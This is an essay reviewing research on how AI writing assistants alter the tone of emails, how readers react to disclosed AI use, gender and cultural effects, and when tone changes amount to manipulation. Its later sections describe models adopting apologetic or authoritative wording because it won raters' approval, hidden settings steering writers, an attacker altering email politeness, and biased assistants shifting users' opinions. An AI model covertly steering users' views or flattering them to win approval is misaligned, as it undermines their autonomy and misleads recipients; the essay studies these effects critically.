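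Either way, the effect could outlast the email. Ana might write more stiffly to Joel the next day, even with the assistant switched off. A test that only compares her drafts with the assistant's rewrites would miss this. It could even be misleading, because as her own drafts became more deferential, the gap between draft and rewrite would shrink and the assistant would seem to be changing her writing less.

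The evidence for all this is thin. Zhang's experiment had 52 participants, and each saw several kinds of suggestion, which makes it easier to detect an effect than if each had seen only one. Even so, a simple paired comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, and significant results from small samples tend to be exaggerated. People who see friendly suggestions and then deferential ones may also guess what the researcher is looking for. The study is an unreviewed master's thesis, and no journal or conference version seems to have followed. Its findings justify a larger experiment, ideally with people writing to someone they know. Ana has known Joel for years, so one odd suggestion may have less effect on how she sees him.

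Hohenstein and colleagues also found that people who had smart replies available rated their partners as less dominant than people without them did. This was one of several outcomes they tested, so it could be chance, but it doesn't contradict Zhang. Google's suggestions were mostly cheerful, and cheerful wording may make the other person seem less intimidating, while apologetic wording may make them seem more remote.

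Ana might take the assistant's suggestion more seriously if she thought the assistant was impartial. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30 who had asked AI how to handle personal relationships. Most said that friends and family tended to back them unconditionally, whereas AI seemed neutral and rational. A user who sees AI this way could easily treat a suggested apology as an outside opinion on where they stand with someone. Some participants thought AI had made them more empathetic, while others had begun to doubt themselves. The researchers specifically recruited people who used AI for relationship advice, so those who had tried it and given up were probably under-represented.

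### The effect of knowing that AI was involved

An assistant can also affect a relationship because the recipient knows or believes that the sender used it. A wording effect is the difference the changed text makes to a reader who is unaware of the AI. A disclosure effect is the difference that learning or believing that AI was used makes to a reader of the same text. Röttger and colleagues measured wording effects, since their readers didn't know that AI might be involved. To measure a disclosure effect, researchers have to keep the text fixed and change what they tell readers about it.

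To study disclosure between friends, Liu, Kang and Wei (2023) asked 208 people to imagine a close friend offering support, giving advice or marking their birthday, either unaided, with help from AI or with help from another person. Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023) reports that people thought a friend who used AI had made less effort, and that they felt less satisfied with the friendship and less certain about it.

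Help from another person had much the same effect as help from AI in Liu's 2023 Ohio State University study, published in the *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships*. This suggests that people mind a friend handing over the effort more than they mind the software. But the experiment had only about 70 people for each kind of help, so it could have missed a modest difference between the two.

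Rank also matters at work. In *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing*, Cardon and Coman (2025) studied how people see managers who write with AI. According to *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025), they surveyed 1,158 US professionals, each of whom read one of eight scenarios about an email congratulating a team. The scenarios varied how much AI had contributed and whether the email came from the participant or their supervisor.

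When the supervisor had used only light assistance, 93% of participants agreed that the supervisor was the email's author, compared with 25% when AI had written most of it and they couldn't see the supervisor's prompt. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 83% considered the supervisor sincere with light assistance, and 40% to 52% with heavy assistance. Participants were much more lenient about their own use of AI. Cardon attributes this to people assuming that they would check an email for their own voice but that a manager wouldn't bother.

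The university's article adds that employees can often detect AI-generated text, but the survey can't show this, because the researchers pointed out which passages AI had written or edited. The survey also left out messages that employees send to a supervisor. If Joel has AI congratulate Ana's team, he has outsourced his appreciation, which was the email's only purpose. Ana's email about the supplier also has a practical purpose, so Joel might care less who wrote it. He might also take her use of AI as a sign that she can't write a simple email.

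It isn't clear whether light editing avoids the penalty. Cardon told USC Marshall that there is "almost no penalty" for it, but the survey compared light assistance with heavier assistance, not with none. When Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann had people disclose that they had used AI only for proofreading, trust still declined, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In a preregistered experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a penalty both for messages written with AI assistance and for those AI wrote entirely. Light editing probably carries a smaller penalty than a full draft, but still some penalty. However, *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found no such effect.

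*The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) separated who wrote a message from who readers believed wrote it. Employees read answers from their own chief executive and from an AI imitating that executive, and correctly identified the AI's answers 59% of the time. They rated answers less helpful when they believed AI had written them, whoever the real author was. That could be because they attributed answers they already disliked to AI. But in a second study, the researchers assigned the labels themselves, and people still rated statements labelled as AI less helpful, regardless of their source.

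A recipient's knowing about the AI can sometimes protect the sender. Hohenstein and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people whose conversation went badly put some of the blame on the AI instead of their partner. Joel might forgive an odd apology if he blamed Ana's assistant for it, but he would then discount her sincere apologies too.

### Do recipients suspect AI in the first place?

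Disclosure effects occur only if the recipient knows or suspects that AI was used. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested whether people become suspicious without prompting. They asked 647 US adults to imagine receiving an email from Alex, who was a grateful friend, a colleague giving feedback, or a stranger applying for a job as a nanny or data analyst. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but participants were told different things about them. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including politeness, sincerity and intelligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score with an average near zero.

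| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about the source | 0.43 |
| AI might have written it all | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it all | −0.94 |

The text was the same in every group, so disclosure caused the drop from 0.39 to −0.94, a very large effect (1.69 standard deviations). But people who knew nothing about the source judged Alex as favourably as those who believed Alex had written every word.

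Zhu and Molnar also estimated how likely people thought AI authorship was when the question came up. If an uncertain reader averages the two known cases according to their probability, then

$$p_{AI} = \frac{I_{\text{uncertain}} - I_{\text{human}}}{I_{\text{AI}} - I_{\text{human}}} = \frac{0.13 - 0.39}{-0.94 - 0.39} \approx 0.2$$

The researchers consider this too trusting, because 46% of the participants had themselves used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But that figure includes anyone who used AI for even one email in that time and wrote nearly all their other messages themselves. A 20% chance that AI wrote an entire email may therefore have been a reasonable guess in late 2024. People may also have suspected more than their ratings suggest and given Alex the benefit of the doubt. The group that knew nothing is better evidence of naivety, because its ratings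 show no discount for possible AI use.

Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that a second experiment, seven months later and with 654 people, gave the same result. It used different messages, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. Participants who knew that AI had written a message thought the sender had put in less mental effort and that the text reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. These two judgments statistically accounted for the penalty, which fits Liu, Kang and Wei's finding about effort. Molnar wrote in The Conversation that people who often used AI themselves were no more suspicious by default than anyone else.

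For everyday messages, wording effects probably matter more often than disclosure effects, though a disclosure effect can do more damage when it occurs. But Alex was imaginary, and participants had never seen Alex's other emails. Joel has hundreds of emails from Ana, so one that doesn't sound like her could make him suspicious, which these experiments couldn't detect.

Disclosure is also awkward for Ana. Admitting that she used AI would probably lower Joel's trust, yet PsyPost describes research in which people preferred open use to secret use when they compared the two directly. These findings are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Someone who reads one labelled email compares it with an email that seems to be the sender's own work, while someone asked about openness compares an honest user with a secretive one. If Joel found out by accident, he would probably make the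 second comparison.

### Lasting relationships

None of these experiments followed a relationship over time. The pairs in Hohenstein and colleagues' study talked for about seven minutes and had no reason to speak again, and Zhu and Molnar's participants never met Alex. Ben-Zion and Lazebnik's three-week field experiment measured whether real colleagues opened and answered emails, but not what they thought of each other.

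There seem to be no long-term studies. Hohenstein and colleagues called for them in 2023, and *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) still lists them as future work. Wan and Hwang asked their participants about long-term effects and got mixed answers. Some saw AI's advice as useful only for the conversation at hand. But these were single interviews, and people are poor judges of how a friendship would have gone without the advice. Another gap, according to *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), is that most earlier work studied partners who were already paired up. Outside an experiment, people can respond to a change of tone by choosing whom to talk to next.

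A simple model shows why a single session reveals so little. Let *d* be how distant Joel seems to Ana, with a starting value of 1. Each assisted email moves her view a fraction *k* of the way towards the distance that the assistant's wording implies, *s*. Ordinary contact with Joel moves it a fraction *c* of the way back towards 1. Her view stops changing when the two pulls balance:

$$k(s-d) = c(d-1) \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{ks + c}{k + c}$$

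Suppose *s* is 4 and *k* is 0.02. The first email then moves Ana's view by only 0.06. If she sees Joel every day and *c* is 0.18, her view settles at 1.3. Now suppose she starts out equally close to a supplier she knows only by email, and *c* is 0.02. The first email has the same effect, but her view settles at 2.5. A one-off experiment would miss this difference because it can estimate only the first email's effect. These numbers are invented, and real people might learn to ignore the assistant, which would reduce *k* over time.

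To learn the rest, researchers would have to give an assistant to randomly chosen pairs of colleagues for several months and periodically ask each person how close and how powerful the other seems. They would also need some emails that the senders wrote without help, to see whether the senders had adopted the assistant's manner.

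## Does the shift depend on who writes, and to whom?

An assistant could barely change the tone of emails on average and still make some people sound much more hesitant or abrupt than they meant to. The model has a few clues about the writer, such as the wording and language of the instruction and the name in the sign-off. Words like "my manager" or "my sister" are clues about the recipient. Researchers have varied these clues separately and found that some matter much more than others.

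### Instructions in a style more common among women

On average, women use some features of English more than men do, including hedges, tag questions such as "isn't it?", the words "we" and "our", and adjectives such as "lovely". Van Koevering and Field tested how models respond when these features appear in the user's instruction. They took 427 real instructions from a collection of chatbot conversations: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each one twice, once in a softened style with more of these features and once in a direct style with fewer. Both versions asked for the same document. The experiment compares styles of instruction rather than women and men, because many people don't fit the average for their gender.

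The softened instructions generally produced plainer emails and job applications from the four models, all of which are now old. For GPT-4, Van Koevering and Field also measured tone:

| Measure of GPT-4's response | Email, softened | Email, direct | Job application, softened | Job application, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality score | 60.2 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Density of politeness markers | 0.0114 | 0.0107 | 0.0044 | 0.0032 |
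| Clout | 15.8 | 14.3 | 38.4 | 35.2 |
| Hedges per response | 1.52 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.85 |

Only the differences in formality and hedges are statistically significant. Politeness did not differ significantly, even though the softened instructions were between 7 and 60 times as polite as the direct ones by the same measure. The politeness of GPT-4's writing seems to have depended on the document, not on how politely the user asked for it. If so, Ana won't get a more deferential email to Joel by saying "could you possibly" to her assistant.

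Clout didn't differ significantly either, and the softened instructions scored slightly higher. Clout here is a simple comparison of confident and tentative words, not LIWC's unpublished formula. The extra hedges are a reason not to rely too heavily on this result, since Körner and colleagues found that writers who use tentative words seem less powerful. GPT-4 also judged which writer seemed more powerful in a small test of 105 pairs of job applications and resignation letters. It chose the direct version 39 times and the softened version 34 times, with 32 ties.

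The effects that appeared were small. The two styles of instruction differed by 15 points on the formality scale, but the resulting emails differed by less than 3. In a follow-up experiment, the reading level of the emails differed by about a third of a US school grade. Real differences between users are probably even smaller, because the softened instructions were exaggerated. Softened instructions that asked for emails averaged nine hedges each, and people rated softened instructions 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for direct ones.

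In that follow-up, the researchers also told the model to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. The name had no significant effect on the complexity of the response, which counts against Van Koevering and Field's suggestion that models may use style as a proxy for gender. If they did, a woman's name should have had some effect too. A simpler explanation is that chatty instructions get chattier responses. In one of their examples, the instruction begins "Let's compose an email together", and the model talks to the user about how to begin before it drafts anything. The complexity of the instruction explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the response, which rules out plain copying but not a general response to chattiness. Whatever the cause, users who write softly would get slightly less formal text, and on average more of them would be women.

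### Do women prefer hesitant suggestions?

In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication*, Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) varied the assistant's tone instead of the instruction's tone. They asked 738 US adults to write an email requesting a promotion. Some wrote unaided, and the rest saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4 that were either self-assured or hesitant. The researchers expected women and people of other minority genders to feel more comfortable with the hesitant suggestions than men would.

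| Share who agreed, or answered "a lot" or "a great deal" | Hesitant: men | Hesitant: women and others | Self-assured: men | Self-assured: women and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant was made for people like me | 65% | 63% | 68% | 69% |
| The assistant sounded like me | 43% | 46% | 50% | 52% |
| I controlled the writing process | 61% | 61% | 48% | 49% |
| The message is mine | 56% | 54% | 41% | 44% |

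None of these answers differed significantly by gender. Both groups felt more control and ownership with the hesitant assistant, perhaps partly because they used less of its text. On average, it wrote 45% of the final email, compared with 55% for the self-assured one. This can't fully explain the difference, because in an exploratory analysis the self-assured suggestions still reduced people's sense of control and ownership after the researchers accounted for how much suggested text people had accepted.

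In the same analysis, feeling that the assistant was "for people like me" mattered more to the sense of control and ownership among women and other minority genders than among men. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so a new experiment needs to confirm the result. Because no manager read the emails, the experiment also can't show whether a self-assured request for promotion works as well for a woman as for a man.

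### Writing about a woman's competence

Colleagues also use assistants to write about each other. If Joel writes Ana's appraisal with an assistant, its suggestions could affect her standing without changing anything she wrote. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) asked 672 people to evaluate two similarly qualified applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John. An autocomplete tool always suggested neutral phrases about John. Its suggestions about Jennifer focused on competence, focused on warmth, or were neutral, depending on the participant's group.

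| Suggestions about Jennifer | People who would enjoy working with her more than with John | Would hire her over John | John's pay advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 126 | 44.6% | $356 |
| Neutral | 149 | 41.5% | $984 |
| Warmth | 158 | 39.7% | $671 |

Each group had about 220 people. People who saw competence suggestions were more likely to trust Jennifer to lead a difficult project than people who saw warmth suggestions (98 compared with 75), but not reliably more likely than people who saw neutral ones. Hiring choices didn't change significantly.

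Liu and colleagues conclude that the competence suggestions eliminated the pay gap, because the gap was statistically significant in the other two groups but not in the competence group. That isn't enough evidence, since two gaps can fall on either side of the significance threshold without being reliably different from each other. John's advantage was $628 smaller with competence suggestions than with neutral ones, but the standard error of that difference, roughly estimated from the published averages and test statistics, is about $450, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

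They interpret Jennifer's lower likeability as a possible backlash against competent women. But when a participant wrote something negative, the competence version could suggest phrases such as "less approachable in group settings". People may have liked Jennifer less because they had just written that she was hard to approach. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to make the same suggestions about John. The firmest result is that people adopted the tool's vocabulary, since 39% of the words in their evaluations of Jennifer came from suggestions they had accepted.

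### Japanese and American emails

Culture made a much larger difference than gender in the experiment by Sakai and colleagues, though they also used much stronger contrasts. They started from the anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between high-context communication, where people leave much of the meaning to shared background, and low-context communication, where they state it outright. To score an email, they counted eight types of indirect wording and 12 types of wording that reduce the imposition on the recipient. These are some of the markers of imposition, with examples adapted to Ana's request:

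| Marker | With the marker | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | I'm sorry to trouble you about the supplier. | (nothing) |
| Polite request form | Would it be possible to decide by Thursday? | Please decide by Thursday. |
| Temporal softener | Please decide whenever suits you. | Please decide by Thursday. |
| Deference to authority | I'll follow your judgment. | I'll accept the quote unless I hear otherwise. |

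The apology and the polite request don't change the content of Ana's message. But the temporal softener removes her deadline, and the deference marker changes what happens if Joel does nothing. The total score therefore counts some changes in content as changes in style.

The 86 Japanese and 89 American participants each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They asked for leave at short notice, objected to a plan and turned down a project. They wrote the first email unaided. For the other two they could edit a ready-made AI draft, one direct and one full of apologies and indirect requests. Without AI, the Japanese participants used significantly more of the markers than the Americans. The drafts changed the number of markers per 100 words, compared with each person's unaided email, by these amounts:

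| Writers | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

An American who used the indirect draft therefore added about five softening expressions to every 100 words. Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. The emails did shift more in those cases, but this can be explained without assuming that people follow a clashing draft more closely. Most of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the emails ended up close to it in style, and the shift was large when the draft was far from how the participants normally write. Japanese participants did resist the direct draft slightly. It supplied 87% of the words in their final emails, compared with 90% for the indirect draft.

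Such a mismatch may be less common in real use, because Sakai and colleagues generated 54 candidate drafts and chose the pairs with the greatest contrast. All three direct drafts came from English prompts, and the Japanese participants saw translations of them. Drafts from Japanese prompts averaged 10.5 markers per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for English prompts. Someone in Osaka who asks for an email in Japanese would therefore usually get something closer to local style. The risk is probably greater for people who have to write in a second language. The models also differed. With English prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 8.7 markers per 100 words and GPT-5.5 used 6.6.

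The American figures cover only people willing to use AI for such emails. The main analysis excluded participants who hadn't opened both drafts, and 97% of the Japanese participants had opened both, compared with 64% of the Americans. The researchers also translated the Japanese emails into English before scoring them. A bilingual coder checked the originals, but a list of English markers can still miss differences between honorific verbs.

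Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied Indian and American writers in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. As Sakai and colleagues recount, autocomplete suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt American patterns in both cultural content and stylistic features such as vocabulary variety. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%. Indians may have found the suggestions more useful or deferred to them more, and the acceptance rate alone doesn't show which. Participants also did general writing rather than writing messages to a particular person, so the study shows a shift in style but not in deference to a recipient.

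Americans in the email experiment changed their style as readily as the Japanese did, so Western writers are also susceptible to a foreign style. But non-Western writers may be the only ones who regularly encounter one. Sakai and colleagues cite several studies in which widely used models lean towards American norms. If that applies to tone, an Indian employee will often receive suggestions in a foreign style, while an American seldom will.

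### Writing to a boss, a brother or a sister

Ana's assistant might also adjust its wording because she mentions that Joel is her manager. Models have learned something about how rank affects English. When Vijjini and colleagues had six models play characters of unequal rank in 576 conversations, the higher-status characters in four of the models said "we" more and "I" less, as human leaders do.

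The size of this effect varied a lot between models. "We" words made up 3.7% of what GPT-4.1's high-status characters said and 2.9% of what its low-status characters said, compared with 4.1% and 3.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. A Qwen and a Phi model showed no significant difference. Instructions didn't reliably remove the effect, since GPT-5 still showed it when the researchers asked for no such difference. Low-status characters didn't echo their partners significantly more than high-status ones did in any of the six models.

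These models were playing characters rather than rewriting email, so the results don't test whether "write to my manager" would lead to a humbler message than "write to my colleague", though they make it plausible. Some difference would be welcome, because most people are more careful with their boss. It would be a problem for Ana if the assistant were more deferential than she is, which somebody could check by comparing its drafts with emails she has written to Joel and to her colleagues.

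The recipient's gender has a more direct effect on what models write. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, used 150 requests for persuasive messages, such as asking a co-worker to swap shifts. They made two versions of each request by adding "female" or "male" before the recipient, and gave both to 13 models. GPT-4o compared the two resulting messages on 19 aspects of persuasive language. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, because order can affect a model's judgment.

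Across the models, messages to women tended to be more polite, affectionate and focused on the relationship, with more appeals to emotion, while messages to men were more direct and relied more on reasoning. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 to persuade a sibling to learn a language together, it described the idea to a brother as a career "game-changer" but wrote to a sister about love and quality time. GPT-5 showed a significantly larger overall difference than the older GPT-4.1, so newer models don't necessarily treat recipients more alike. GPT-5 mini produced a similar pattern in 15 other languages.

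People rarely write "my female co-worker", and the unusual wording may have led the models to treat gender as relevant. A first name might have less effect. The sender's name had no effect in Van Koevering and Field's experiment, though they measured different things. The scores also describe the messages, not how real women or men would respond to them. Still, the difference in reasoning could matter more than the difference in warmth. If Ana's manager were a woman, an assistant might draft a friendlier message that gives her fewer of the facts she needs to choose a supplier.

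### Access to a valued style, or the price of being taken seriously?

Employers reward a particular way of writing, which some people learn at home or at university and others don't. An assistant can help anyone write that way. Experiments on readers support this optimistic interpretation. In the political paragraphs that Röttger and colleagues tested, assistance made writers seem more educated and more likely to be native speakers of English, and the writers who had sounded least confident gained the most in perceived confidence. That could greatly help someone applying for a job in a second language. Kadoma and colleagues also found that women felt as comfortable with a self-assured style as men did, which counts against the idea that such a style belongs to men.

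On a pessimistic interpretation, the same tools turn one group's style into a requirement for everyone. Van Koevering and Field object to advising users to write more directly, because this puts the burden of fixing the model on the people it serves badly. Software could rephrase users' instructions first, but that takes extra computation, which Van Koevering and Field describe as "putting a price on women-associated linguistic features". They also worry about a feedback loop in which people who get worse results gradually abandon their own way of writing, or use the tools less. Sakai and colleagues extend the concern to recipients, whose expectations may change as more of their emails come from AI.

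Much of the disagreement depends on whether readers judge writers against a fixed standard or against each other. Suppose readers rate unassisted emails 60 out of 100 for confidence and assisted ones 68, and give credit only for being above average.

| Share of people using an assistant | Average email | Credit for an assisted email | Credit for an unassisted email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60.8 | +7.2 | −0.8 |
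| 90% | 67.2 | +0.8 | −7.2 |

In both cases, people who use the assistant have an 8-point advantage over those who don't. When few people have it, nearly all of that advantage is a reward for using it, but when nearly everyone has it, most of the advantage is a penalty for going without. Each interpretation could therefore be right at a different time, and an experiment that measures only the 8-point difference can't tell them apart. If readers used a fixed standard instead, people who wrote unaided would lose no points as others adopted the tools.

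The borrowed style may also work better for some writers than for others. A Japanese employee who sends a supervisor a direct, American-style refusal may seem rude, even if the email is clear. Women might similarly be judged badly for sounding assertive, but Liu and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence for this because the suggestions it used also made Jennifer sound unfriendly.

There is currently better evidence that AI assistance benefits individual writers than that it raises the standard readers expect. Röttger and colleagues measured the benefits with thousands of readers, but none of these experiments tested whether people judge unassisted writing more harshly once assistance becomes common. The pessimistic case is also stronger for culture than for gender. Softened instructions changed an email's formality by less than 3 points and did not change its politeness, while a direct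 draft led to nearly four fewer softening expressions per 100 words in a Japanese employee's writing to a supervisor.

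## When does a change of tone count as manipulation?

Anyone who writes a polite email is trying to influence the reader, and few people would call that manipulation. If Ana thanks Joel in advance because she wants a decision by Thursday, he can see what she is doing and allow for it. The case is harder to judge if the assistant added the thanks, if Ana didn't notice them, or if somebody else decided that her emails should sound grateful.

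### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily discover it by examining why they decided as they did. Persuasion gives people reasons to consider, and coercion takes away their other options, but both usually happen in the open.

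On this account, people can manipulate others without lying, by framing true facts selectively or playing on their guilt. A rewrite could therefore manipulate Joel without changing any facts about the supplier. Good intentions don't remove the harm. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms even people who end up better off, because they no longer act for reasons they recognise as their own.

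In *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), Klenk and Hancock dispute this last step. They argue that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy instead of assuming it does. If Joel never noticed that software had softened Ana's email, that alone doesn't show he lost control of his decision.

A second problem is that guilt trips can be manipulative without being hidden, as Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) point out in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. Suppose an assistant added "I've barely slept for worrying about this quote" to Ana's email. Joel might see exactly what the sentence was for and give in anyway. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at hidden influence, but that is hard to accept, since guilt often works on people who know what is happening.

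### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Susser and colleagues' definition requires a manipulator with intentions, which makes it hard to apply to software. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) wanted an account that would also cover systems whose designers never meant them to manipulate anyone. They set out four properties that a definition could use, without settling on one definition. The last column shows how these properties apply to Ana's emails.

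| Property | Meaning | Question about a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour increased the system's reward during training | Did people give apologetic rewrites higher ratings? |
| Intent | The system seems to reason or plan about how the behaviour serves some objective | Would the apologies stop if they no longer won approval? |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences | Does Ana know that the assistant makes her more deferential? Does Joel? |
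| Harm | The person is worse off than they would otherwise have been | Would Ana's own wording have got her a better answer? |

None of these is easy to establish. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent in software, but a definition without it would count accidents as manipulation. Harm depends on what the rewritten message is compared with. Ana's rewritten email might be worse than her best draft but much better than the one she would have sent while angry. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They consider an influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully assent to it, and coercion if people know about it but don't assent.

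### A side effect of training

Suppose Ana's assistant adds two apologies because the people who rated its answers during training liked apologetic ones. This is a plausible cause of tone shifts, though nobody has shown it for rewriting. By Susser and colleagues' definition, the added apologies aren't manipulation, because nobody meant to influence Joel's decision.

The model's reward depended on people who judged its text, not on how recipients like Joel reacted. Training therefore gave it an incentive to please people in Ana's position but none to change what Joel thinks of her. If this side effect manipulates anybody, it is more likely to be Ana, who accepts the email because it looks considerate. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar possibility, that models sound authoritative even when they are wrong because authoritative language fooled the people rating them.

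A developer who didn't intend to manipulate users may still be responsible for doing so. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts and regulators could look at an AI's foreseeable effects, much as they do in negligence cases. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator need only pursue some aim and be reckless about the means. A company that had measured the extra apologies, knew its users didn't want them and released the assistant anyway would come close to being reckless in this sense. A company that never measured them would look more innocent, which is uncomfortable because it rewards not checking.

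### A tone chosen by the company

Now suppose Ana's employer sets up the assistant to soften any message to a manager and doesn't tell the staff. The employer now intends the change and benefits from it, since managers will get fewer sharp emails. The setting also relies on people accepting an assistant's text without editing it, a tendency Röttger and colleagues observed.

This meets Susser and colleagues' definition, at least when the softer draft changes what Ana decides to send. She thinks she is choosing a clearer version of her own email, while her employer is steering her towards deference. Joel is a target too, because he may feel less urgency about the supplier and has no way of knowing why. If he chose the setting himself, he isn't being manipulated.

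The same setting would be much less objectionable as a visible switch labelled "softer tone for managers". Susser and colleagues make a similar distinction for nudges, which are changes to how people encounter a choice. They consider a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people make decisions, but not if it is open and helps people correct such a weakness.

Companies can already slant what their AI tools write. An audit of X's Grok feature traced a political slant largely to one instruction written by the company. But you can't tell from the output alone whether a company chose a slant. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the author's voice and meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, mostly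 in consistent directions. For example, when Gemma 3 12B improved posts from Twitter, it made them more favourable to every topic except atheism. Someone who saw only those posts might wrongly suspect a political agenda.

### A hostile party between sender and recipient

The clearest case of manipulation is someone secretly changing Ana's emails before Joel reads them. Sharevski, Treebridge and Westbrook (2019), in *Manipulation of Perceived Politeness in a Web-based Email Discourse*, warn that an attacker could damage a working relationship this way by altering only the politeness of the messages. For example, a rival company could turn a team against its leader.

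To test whether recipients would react, they showed two emails to 36 native English speakers from a US university's research pool. Participants imagined that both came from Sidney, a colleague they had never met. The first bluntly stated the need for a budget. The second began "I know you are busy", asked for a half-hour meeting, and explained that the budget was for a proposal due that day. After each email, participants described how much it imposed on them and how they perceived the power difference and social distance between themselves and Sidney.

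Of the 36, 32 thought the polite email imposed more than the blunt one. Twenty-nine thought the recipient had gained power, including seven who now saw the two people as equals. Twenty-five thought Sidney had become more distant, while eight thought Sidney had become closer. Politeness theory implies roughly this pattern if recipients infer the relationship from the wording.

The two emails don't make the same request. The second adds a meeting and a deadline, so it would fail the content test described earlier, and a meeting is an imposition however polite the request. The difference in content doesn't explain the increase in power as easily, since a same-day deadline would, if anything, make the sender seem more demanding. But a request to meet is easier to refuse than a statement that "we need a budget". Everyone also saw the blunt email first, which made the contrast obvious. Sharevski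 and colleagues treat the results as initial support for the idea, which is about as much as the results can show.

If such an attack worked on Joel, it would be manipulation by any of these standards. The attacker has misrepresented Ana to someone whose opinion matters to her, but hasn't influenced her own decisions. She could become a target too if Joel started replying stiffly, because she would then draw conclusions about him from a coldness the attacker had caused.

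| Case | Does it manipulate Ana? | Does it manipulate Joel? |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect of training | Probably not, though training may favour text that wins her approval without serving her | No, though it may mislead him |
| Employer's hidden setting | Yes, if it changes what she decides to send | Yes, if it affects his decision and he doesn't know about the setting |
| Hostile party | Not at first | Yes |

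### Can suggestions change what the writer thinks?

If a hidden setting changed only Ana's wording, she could find and correct the changes by rereading her emails. It would be more serious if the suggestions also changed what she thought. In Zhang's small experiment, deferential suggestions seemed to make writers see a relationship as more distant, but the larger experiments have tested for changes in opinions rather than in how writers see their relationships.

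In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad. The researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to go along with writers who argued firmly for the other side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers later answered a survey about their own views.

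The suggestions affected both what people wrote and what they said they believed. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the view it favored, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that view. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, found the same kind of shift in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, about which people might have firmer views than they do about social media.

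In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, who also worked on the first experiment, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations". That fits what the researchers did, because they chose the bias and hid it. Jakesch and colleagues use the more neutral term "latent persuasion" because a commercial model could favour an opinion by accident. They chose an unusually strong bias to learn what was possible, so an ordinary assistant would presumably have a smaller effect.

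Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the influence works in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session so the writers could explain what they had been thinking. They also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the first experiment.

Suggestions appeared within a second or two of a pause, often before people had worked out what to write next. Many writers then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out their own view, which is much harder. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another read the first few suggestions in full before accepting them, then began accepting them without reading to the end.

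In the larger set of sessions, people with the favourable assistant also wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying. The median assisted writer took only about a quarter of the words from suggestions, but the suggested topics also turned up in what people wrote themselves. That could partly be because the model based its suggestions on what people had already typed. But this can't explain the difference between the two assistants' users, because people were assigned to them at random.

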